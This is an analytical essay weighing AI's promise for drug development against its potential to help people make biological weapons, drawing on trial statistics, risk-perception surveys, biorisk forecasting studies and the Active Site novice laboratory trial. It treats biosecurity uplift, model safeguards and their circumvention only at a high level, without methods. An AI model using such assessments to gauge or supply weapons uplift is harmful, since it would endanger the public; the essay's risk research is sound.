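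For medicine, which of these two pictures is right depends on whether AI makes each trial more likely to succeed. If AI chose targets well enough to double the phase 2 success rate, from 29% to 58%, the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval would also double, from 7.9% to 15.8%. Companies would need to start about six drugs for each approval instead of 13, so they could produce twice as many medicines with roughly the same number of phase 1 trials. If AI only supplied more candidates of the same quality, the extra candidates would wait for trials that companies could not afford to run.

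Neither change would make any single trial shorter. One way to do that, as Amodei argues, is to find drugs that work better. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a drug and a placebo, a trial needs

patients per group = 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²,

where *d* is the size of the difference and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. In the rentosertib trial, *s* was roughly 180 mL. If the drug's true effect is 119 mL, about 37 patients per group would be enough to detect it. If the true effect is half as large, researchers would need about four times as many. Better drugs could therefore save a great deal of the time that companies spend on recruiting patients.

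But researchers still have to wait for the disease to change. Psoriasis is visible on the skin, so a trial can show a clear result in 16 weeks, but lung scarring takes longer to assess. AI could help if it found early signs that reliably predict how patients will do later. Researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full time to know that the signs are reliable.

Safety is a further obstacle. If a side effect harms one person in 1,000, a trial has to give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Takeda's phase 3 results for zasocitinib cover nearly 3,000 patients, far more than Takeda would have needed just to show that such an effective drug works. AI could make trials of that size unnecessary only if it predicted rare harms as well as benefits and regulators trusted its predictions. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing is core to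 the scientific method and that people will still have to confirm AI's predictions, at least in the short and medium term.

AI developers could earn that trust by publishing predictions of trial results before the trials end. If their systems could reliably predict which drugs would fail phase 2, companies would save a lot of money even before regulators changed the rules. The record so far gives little reason to think AI can do this yet, but models have improved so quickly that drugs designed five years ago are poor evidence of what today's models could predict.

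### What carries over to the risk

The record of drug development is also evidence about new biological designs made for other purposes. AI seems to have become better at designing molecules than at predicting what they will do to a disease in a living person. Most ordinary drugs fail phase 2 even after years of professional testing in the laboratory and in animals, and the ten AI-discovered drugs show no clear improvement. This weak prediction could limit any new design whose effect depends on what happens inside a living body. Someone who expects AI to make new harmful designs reliable without testing should therefore also expect phase 2 success rates to rise sharply. Those rates are public, so we can check whether they do.

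Drugs probably fail more often than harmful designs would, because a drug has to improve a sick person's health without causing serious harm, while a harmful design has fewer requirements to meet. Nobody knows how large the difference is.

Weak prediction matters much less when someone copies something that already exists, because its effects are known. In medicine, for example, doctors could try baricitinib against COVID within months because the drug already existed. The poor record of new drugs is therefore a reason to doubt predictions of entirely new weapons, but it offers little reassurance about known ones.

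Rentosertib's 18-month timeline is also some evidence that AI could save a state weapons programme years of design work, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could help amateurs.

Approval delays limit only medicine, but official review takes just 1.3 of the 10.5 years between phase 1 and approval. Trials take the other 9.2 years. Regulators require these trials and make them longer, but companies would need some of them anyway to find out whether their drugs work. When a drug fails phase 2 because it doesn't help patients, the obstacle is ignorance of biology, which would remain without the regulator.

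Whether the shortage of AI-discovered cures suggests that AI poses little danger depends on the cause of the shortage. Someone who blames slow regulation can't treat the shortage as evidence that AI is too weak to help an attacker, because attackers face no regulator. Someone who thinks the cause is that AI is still bad at predicting what happens in living bodies has a reasonable argument against the risk from new biological designs, but should also expect new kinds of medicine to arrive slowly.

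## What surveys and forecasts show about holding both beliefs

People tend to think a technology they like is both useful and safe, and one they dislike is neither. Expecting AI to bring both great medical benefits and great biological risks runs against this tendency. Surveys show the same tendency in opinions about AI in general, though it is weaker among AI experts than among the public. There is much less evidence about opinions on medicine and weapons, because researchers have usually asked about benefits and risks in separate surveys.

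### What people like seems both useful and safe

In the world, benefit and risk probably tend to rise together. According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), this is because a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but society would probably ban a dangerous activity that was useless.

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that the riskier people think an activity is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is, and that this pattern is linked to their overall opinion of the activity. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people base both judgements on their general feeling about the activity. Another is that people reason carefully but rate the net risk, after subtracting the benefits.

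Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test the first explanation. In one, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which should make them rely more on feeling. The researchers calculated correlations between the risk and benefit ratings. A correlation can range from −1 (one rating always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1.

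Across the items that a single student rated, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 for hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a borderline difference. Across students who rated the same item, it averaged −0.37 for hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The second comparison is closer to the question of whether people who expect more from AI also fear it less. It suggests that when people take their time, those who see more benefit in something have only a weak tendency to see less risk in it, though the sample was small.

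In the other experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read short passages that discussed either the risks or the benefits, and rated the technologies again. A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't discuss benefits.

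Individual students were less predictable than these averages suggest. Only half of the passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as the researchers predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much each kind of passage changed the rating of the subject it didn't mention.

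| Message of the passage | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 points |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 points |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 points |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 points (the theory predicted a rise) |

A typical change of a point or less on a ten-point scale is a real bias, but people can still believe in both large benefits and large risks. The published correlations, −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British, make the effect look larger because the researchers calculated each from 12 group averages, one for each combination of passage and technology, and averaging hides most of the variation between people. Finucane and colleagues had earlier found −0.75 by the same method.

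If the same is true of AI in biology, warnings about weapons could make people doubt the promised cures, and good news about cures could make them worry less about weapons. But disappointing news about cures would not necessarily make them worry more about weapons.

Efendic and colleagues leave open why the ratings move together. They point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. If so, someone who rates AI as low-risk may be expressing approval, and might give a quite different answer if asked for the probability of a particular disaster.

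### Opinions about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, looked for this pattern in opinions about AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant was given 15 scenarios chosen at random from a list of 71, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely each scenario was to happen within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally and how useful it would be. The table shows how each person's average ratings were related.

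| Correlation between | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Likelihood and risk | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Risk ratings account for about 41% of the variation in benefit ratings among the public but only 9% among the experts. These shares are the squares of the correlations between the two ratings. The experts' risk and benefit ratings were therefore much less closely related, as you would expect if experts relied less on a general feeling about AI.

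The design may exaggerate both correlations. Someone who happened to get mostly attractive scenarios would report high benefits and low risks whatever they thought of AI in general. This would affect both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Members of the public who thought the scenarios more likely tended to rate both their risks and their benefits slightly higher, as we would expect from Amodei's argument. But these correlations were much weaker than the tendency to see AI as either good and safe or bad and dangerous.

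None of this shows that a person who rates AI as useful and safe is wrong or inconsistent. The scenarios cover many uses of AI, and some are both useful and safe, unlike a capability that people could use to make either medicines or weapons.

### How experts estimated the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asks for probabilities instead of ratings. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

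The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The experts' median estimate of the risk if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for AI that did well on the test. The gap could be chance in a group of 46, but the 1.5% should have been clearly the lower figure, because the ability to make a virus should matter far more than a test score. Perhaps the experts assumed that AI good enough to pass the test would soon give many people the practical skill. If so, the Active Site trial is a reason to lower the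 1.5% estimate, because AI gave beginners in the trial no clear advantage in completing the work.

The 1.25% fell to 0.4% if both AI companies kept their leading models private and stopped users from getting around the safeguards, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that AI could give many people a dangerous ability without greatly increasing the risk of an epidemic. That could justify expecting large benefits and small risks, but it depends on precautions that governments and companies may not take.

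An AI that could match top virologists would presumably help people develop vaccines as well. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, mentions excitement about such benefits, but the researchers recruited the experts to estimate risks. So we can't tell whether the experts who raised their risk estimates most would also have become more hopeful about medicine.

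### Who predicted the Active Site result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, another of the institute's studies, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results of the Active Site trial were known. The forecasters predicted what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks.

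| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the random resamplings of the data. Of the 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

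The virologists mainly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. They thought three in ten beginners could succeed with only the internet and eight weeks in a laboratory, which is surprising if tacit knowledge is as great a barrier as some sceptics believe. Judging by the medians, the virologists expected AI to increase the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The superforecasters predicted the success rates better, but the virologists were more accurate about how little AI would help.

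The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The median among the 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial was not very different, at 0.18%.

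Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates.

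The forecasters had good reasons to lower their estimates of the overall risk only slightly after such a surprising result. The trial tested beginners using 2025 models, while the forecast was about 2028 and also covered accidents and attacks by trained people. The forecasters did take the result into account, since they lowered their estimates of what beginners could do by much more.

Their answers to a hypothetical question are harder to reconcile. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Yet before the real results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% to succeed with AI in 2025 and put the risk at only 0.3%. This suggests that many forecasters hadn't connected their views about laboratory skill with their views about risk. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because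 the forecasters had also expected more than 5% to succeed without AI, and the median answers may have come from different people.

The institute's two studies show a similar gap. Experts in the first estimated a 1.5% risk if AI passed a virology test. AI had passed that test by the time of the second study, but the second group's median estimate was still 0.3%. These were different people answering a slightly different question, and some may have assumed that safeguards would work. Even so, experts' predictions of what they would believe if AI reached a milestone may be a poor guide to what experts believe once it has.

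Forecasters expected too little of AI on the virology test and too much of it in the laboratory. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low if the forecasters overreacted to one disappointing result.

### One panel's forecasts of benefits and risks

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to asking the same people about both benefits and risks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. The institute asked the panel about risks in May and June 2026 and about benefits in the next round.

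*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report on the first of these rounds, covers catastrophes in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts considered two futures. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

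| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next round, the panel forecast that rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. That rise would be large, but much smaller than the doubling of the human lifespan that Amodei expects.

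As a group, the experts expect more capable AI to increase both the benefits and the risks. They compared the same AI scenarios across several dates, which avoids one of the most common mistakes in such comparisons. The rapid-progress scenario also includes machines that can do physical work, which largely removes the barrier of manual skill.

The forecasts provide little information about biological weapons in particular. For smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer named deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Longer lives could come from better care as well as new medicines. LEAP has asked more narrowly what share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs, but sales measure commercial success, not how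 much patients benefit.

The panel's results also show how much the wording of a question matters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one of these smaller disasters by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. But in the survey by Brauner and colleagues, the public rated AI as riskier than the experts did. The two surveys involved different people, but someone can easily feel that AI is dangerous without thinking a specific disaster is likely, or the reverse.

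### What averages can't show

Group averages cannot show whether individuals hold consistent beliefs. Suppose a survey finds that half of people expect large medical benefits from AI and half expect large biological risks. It could be that one half expects both and the other half neither, or that everyone expects only one of the two.

Knowing how many people hold each of two beliefs can leave the share who hold both very uncertain. If a share *a* of people hold one belief and a share *b* hold the other, the share who hold both is at least *a* + *b* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for its first Public Record poll, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's as one of their top three hopes for AI. The poll also asked about harms, and the published results imply that at least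 a quarter of people, but less than half, were worried about terrorism. The share who both hoped for cures and worried about terrorism could therefore be anything from zero to 48%.

The questions also differed, because people could choose only three hopes from a list of 17 but could report being worried about as many of the 20 harms as they liked. Someone can hope for a cure without expecting one, or worry about an attack they think is very unlikely. These answers therefore don't show that Americans believe more strongly in AI's benefits than in its risks.

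Asking people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks doesn't show whether they believe strongly in both. In a June 2026 poll of 3,488 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The last group could include people who expect AI to transform the world for better and worse, as well as people who expect it to change very little.

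Comparisons between groups can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 84% of AI experts and 44% of the US public are positive about AI's effect on medical care. LEAP's experts also gave a major AI disaster a higher probability than the public did, so experts as a group seem to expect both more benefit and more harm. But the most hopeful experts could be the least worried, as the correlation of −0.30 in the German survey suggests.

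Some evidence does link the beliefs of individuals. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's own staff about the economy. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. People seem able, whether or not they work for an AI company, to connect what AI can do with the harm it may cause, at least for jobs.

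Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person among Claude users interviewed in 159 countries. One lawyer, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. This is compatible with the negative correlations in other surveys, because nearly everyone may feel some of both while those who feel more hope still tend to feel less alarm. The interviews covered only people who had chosen to use Claude, and many of their concerns had nothing to do with biology.

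No respondents in these surveys answered matched questions about both medicines and weapons. A good survey would describe one level of AI capability and one date. Each respondent would then estimate how many more new medicines would reach patients each year and how much the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise. They would also say who they imagine using the AI and which steps they expect to remain bottlenecks.

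The researchers could also use Finucane and colleagues' method, giving some people only good news about AI-designed medicines and seeing whether their estimates of the weapons risk fell. A fall could be reasonable if the news were about faster vaccines, which are a reason to expect fewer deaths from an attack. But a better psoriasis pill wouldn't prevent those deaths, so if news about one also lowered people's estimates, the most likely explanation would be their general feeling about AI.

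## Telling motivated reasoning from justified differences

A general feeling about AI can distort people's estimates even if they don't care what the answer is, whereas motivated reasoning begins with wanting a particular answer. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like, because they want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wishes affect how they build that justification, including which facts they remember, which standards of evidence they apply and how hard they look for flaws.

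In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among the men, to whom the claimed danger did not apply.

Later critics have questioned how often researchers can identify a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) pointed out that in typical studies of political reasoning, the people who want a conclusion to be true also tend to believe it already, and it is reasonable to doubt a result that conflicts with what you believe. Suppose one person thinks there is a 5% chance that AI greatly increases biological risk, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if AI does greatly increase the risk as if it doesn't. The first person should raise their estimate to about 17%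 and the second to 80%, so the first may look stubborn even after responding correctly to the evidence.

In *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticises people who apply a strict standard only to claims they dislike. He imagines a cattle thief who argues that nobody can own a cow because nothing stays the same from one moment to the next. The thief ignores this argument when he wants the bank to recognise him as the man who deposited the money. The anonymous biologist who demanded data about the danger of AI, but none about the lives it could save, did something similar.

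People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) called this solution aversion. In one of their experiments, 22% of Republicans agreed with a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market. Another experiment found a similar bias among supporters of gun control, who took violent break-ins less seriously when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

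These experiments were fairly small, and a less damning explanation may account for their results: people trust a scientific claim less when it seems to come from their political opponents. Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma (2017) also found that American conservatives accepted climate change more readily after reading about free-market solutions, but that result fits both explanations too. Solution aversion is therefore a good reason to check your own thinking, but it is weak grounds for accusing other people of motivated reasoning.

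### Four tests

These ideas suggest some tests that anyone can apply to an argument about AI in biology:

1. Swap the words "medicine" and "weapon". If the argument now seems weak, find the fact that makes the difference.
2. Write down how capable the AI is, and in what year, for each claim. They should match.
3. When a new result bears on both beliefs, check that both change.
4. Imagine that the danger, or the promise, called for a policy you like. The evidence should seem just as strong.

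An investor might expect AI to bring many more medicines by 2035 but dismiss the weapons risk because chatbots didn't help beginners much in a 2025 trial. Swapping medicine for weapons gives the argument that AI won't help medicine because chatbots didn't help beginners much in 2025. The investor would object that drug researchers aren't beginners and that AI will be far better by 2035. Both objections are fair, but some attackers also have training, and they may have the AI of 2035 too. The investor can still point out that drug companies have more staff and better equipment than most attackers. That justifies expecting AI to help medicine more than weapons development, but by a smaller margin than the investor first assumed.

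Now suppose a new trial finds that AI is a good laboratory coach. The investor had thought there was a 30% chance that AI coaches well, and the trial's result is four times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, so the chance should rise to 63%. If AI coaches well, the investor expects 60 new medicines a year and a 0.6% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. If it doesn't, the figures are 50 medicines and 0.2%. The expected number of medicines therefore rises from 53 to 56, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.32% to 0.45%. The risk has grown by about 40% and the benefit by only 6%, but the investor is consistent because both changes follow from the same new belief about coaching.

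### The 2023 dispute over open models

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, examined the evidence about biological weapons in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on open models, which anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn looked for evidence that AI gives people something they can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking it stops them from making weapons.

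According to 1a3orn, none of the paper's citations did this. Some led to Anthropic's own judgements, based on data outsiders couldn't see. Others led to an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No group used only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the chatbots added. A newer experiment by some of the same researchers had the same flaw.

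An author of the newer paper agreed in the comments that a search-engine group would have made the study much more rigorous. The author accepted that the study didn't show that existing open models significantly increased the risk, but said its main point was about future models. The author then asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research, or on biology generally, over the next three to ten years. If they wouldn't, the author asked what made weapons different.

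1a3orn's answer to the swap test is consistent because it assumes the same effect on honest and terrorist laboratories. 1a3orn suggested that language models might speed up laboratory work as spreadsheets do, and that making both kinds of laboratory 40% faster would probably be good for the world overall. Whether it would be good depends on how much harm the terrorists could do.

An earlier comparison in the post is weaker. 1a3orn wrote that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open AI brought forward cures for several cancers. The arithmetic is right, since cancer kills millions of people every year and a hundred such attacks would kill 500. But as the paper's author objected, it compares cures from a future AI with a past attack, and anthrax is a poor guide to a disease that spreads from person to person. 1a3orn replied that one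 of the criticised papers had itself used anthrax as an example. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with 1a3orn's statement in the same exchange that big breakthroughs probably wouldn't come from language models.

People on both sides shifted between talking about existing models and future ones. 1a3orn described the policy paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, but commenters pointed out that its authors explicitly did not claim existing models were too risky. They wanted developers to assess future models and hold back any whose risks outweighed their benefits. Another commenter complained that an author of the newer experiment had recently spoken as if the 2023 release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth.

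1a3orn was right about the missing comparison groups, and the same standard should apply to evidence of AI's benefits. The rentosertib project and GPT-5's work on the DNA-copying procedure also lacked comparison groups.

The accusation about motives was weaker. 1a3orn reported that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The funder may have wanted to know the truth and the experiments were badly designed, or it may have paid for citations to support a ban. A commenter whose employer also received money from Open Philanthropy could remember only one project that the funder had suggested. Another noted that it had funded the Future of Humanity Institute. 1a3orn had cited a paper by a researcher there as evidence that knowledge isn't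 the main obstacle to making weapons, so the funder had supported people on both sides of the question. After criticism, 1a3orn made the post's ending more tentative.

Readers of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what followed from it. One thought the charge against Open Philanthropy was too important to ignore. Another said that even a flawed study was enough to justify temporary regulation. But this study can't be the reason to regulate, because it would have produced much the same results if the chatbots had added nothing to what people could find with a search engine. It may still be sensible to regulate before the evidence is in.

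### Reactions to the Active Site trial

1a3orn also complained that none of this research could have found that open models were safe. The Active Site trial, however, had a comparison group, and its result could have gone either way. Active Site names three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up; Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work; and the Packard Foundation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but that funders had no authority over the design. The result was published even though it was inconvenient for anyone who wanted proof of danger.

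Some people found the trial mildly reassuring. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), said it suggested that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores alone. *Bio hazards* (2026), a news article, found "some reassurance for the time being" in the models' mistakes, but quoted Righetti's warning not to dismiss the few beginners who produced a harmless virus. The article also reported that Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. *From cyber-security to biosecurity* said that public models "fortunately" still seemed to give novices little practical help, but that nobody had tested the practical abilities of newer models such as Mythos. All three limit their reassurance to particular models and dates, so they pass the second test.

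Others thought the trial had studied the wrong people or the wrong situation. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told *Bio hazards* that she worried particularly about people with some expertise. If better AI helps such people before it helps beginners, a trial of beginners will show the risk late. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, proposes a test in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Small drug companies already send work to outside laboratories, so AI design help that was useful in this arrangement should also be useful to them.

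The most detailed challenge came from SecureBio and RAND. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues (2026) reread the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials for the DNA task, the trial had recorded 56 as asking for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

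Those 12 are 21% of the 56 people who seemed to have the right materials, but 41% of the 29 who used them correctly. So the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared, and the models' bad advice may have been a bigger one. We can't be sure, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and therefore think a new trial could find a larger benefit from AI.

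A sceptic might call SecureBio's reanalysis motivated reasoning. SecureBio warns about biological risk, and nine days earlier it had published an essay disputing the idea that inexperience keeps people safe. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argued that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, although expert judgement takes years. Kunda's theory predicts that people will look harder for flaws in a result they dislike. But the flaw SecureBio found seems to be real, and other researchers with access to the notebooks could check it. A fairer question is whether SecureBio would examine a welcome result as closely, such as the large gains in the computer study it helped to run.

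Anyone who expects more danger from novices because of the reanalysis should also expect AI to be more useful for training honest students.

### Who drew the lesson for honest research?

Most people who discussed the Active Site result wrote only about risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the result changed their estimates of an outbreak, and their report doesn't cover forecasts for medicine. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says that AI doesn't yet significantly help novices with practical work but does help substantially with computational biology. It values such studies for what they show about biosecurity risk, although drug designers, who do much of their work on computers, could learn at least as much from these studies.

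Righetti mentions legitimate research only in passing. He writes that AI "will hopefully become more useful for science" and that unnecessary refusals will matter more as it does, but he doesn't say whether the trial's results make this greater usefulness more or less likely.

The trial's researchers noted that their result differs from demonstrations in which AI helped trained scientists work faster, and suggested that experts can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. This difference in skill justifies expecting AI to help professional laboratories more than untrained attackers, but it also implies that AI would help trained attackers more than untrained ones.

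*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), also from the University of Virginia, gives the clearest statement of the matching lesson in discussing the much smaller Los Alamos trial. It says that skill is often the real bottleneck in biology, which matters for "both scientific productivity and biosecurity". The author, who trained in a laboratory, adds that much of the everyday difficulty of research comes from the gap between describing an experiment and doing it.

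Few people drew this lesson, probably because Active Site designed the trial to measure a danger and biosecurity specialists read it first. This omission is a weakness in the discussion, but it doesn't show that any of them would resist the lesson if someone pointed it out.

### Who gains from which belief

Everyone in the argument has something to gain:

| Group | What they could gain | Beliefs that would help |
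|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Customers, investment and influence over regulation | Large benefits; also large risks if the rules suit them, or small risks if the rules are costly |
| Investors in AI and drug companies | Higher share prices and fewer restrictions | Large benefits, small risks |
| Biologists who want access | Fewer refusals from AI and fewer rules for their own work | Small risks |
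| Biosecurity groups | Grants and demand for their tests | Large risks |
| Critics of the industry | Readers and political influence | Exaggerated benefits; risks either exaggerated or neglected |

Jetelina wondered, in the article that Portside republished, whether AI companies' warnings were meant to make their technology look powerful before a sale of shares or to distract from complaints about their wealth, power and use of natural resources. She didn't know, but guessed the truth was somewhere in the middle. Such suspicions are hard to test because a company's interests could explain almost anything it said. If it had played down the risk, critics could have said it wanted to avoid regulation.

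Biologists have interests as well. In Rasmussen (2026), *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a virologist mocks biosecurity "scenarios" as fiction that people use when they lack evidence. She contrasts the AI industry with virologists, who have to obey several layers of regulation. Virologists would benefit if people worried less about their field, but they also know what the work involves. Her complaint would be fairer if she also applied it to hopeful scenarios, such as a century of medical progress in a decade.

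People who test AI have a subtler interest. Righetti's call for regular trials, for example, also mentions that Active Site is hiring. A worrying result would support more trials because the risk would need monitoring, and a reassuring result would also support them because it would soon be out of date.

### Why motives settle so little

An incentive is a reason to trust someone's word less, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. If an executive would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. With an experiment, we don't have to rely only on the researchers' word, because others can examine how they did it. 1a3orn's best criticism, that there was no comparison group, would be just as good if nobody knew who funded the research.

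People also write for different audiences. The author who replied to 1a3orn explained that an experiment makes the danger clearer to policymakers than a statement from experts. This is an understandable reason to stage a demonstration, but it doesn't make the demonstration better evidence. Writers with consistent beliefs may leave cures out of an essay meant to persuade legislators, or weapons out of one meant to recruit scientists.

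Some differences in the evidence come from the law. Regulators require trials of medicines in people, but a full demonstration that AI can help someone make a biological weapon would probably violate the treaty banning such weapons, according to *Bio hazards*. After being warned that others might think they were developing weapons, Microsoft researchers never made the sequences they had designed to test DNA screening. A sceptic who insists on a complete demonstration is therefore asking for evidence that honest researchers can't provide. But researchers can run trials of harmless tasks with proper comparison groups, so legal limits don't justify every gap in the evidence.

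Specialists who discuss only AI's biological benefits or only its risks often lack expertise in the other. A virologist may have no useful opinion about phase 2 trials, and a drug developer may know little about why terrorists fail. Many biosecurity specialists also avoid publishing details that could help an attacker, which can make their case look weaker than it is and prevents outsiders from checking it. Asking a specialist to estimate the side they left out, assuming the same AI and the same year, will reveal more than guessing at their motives.
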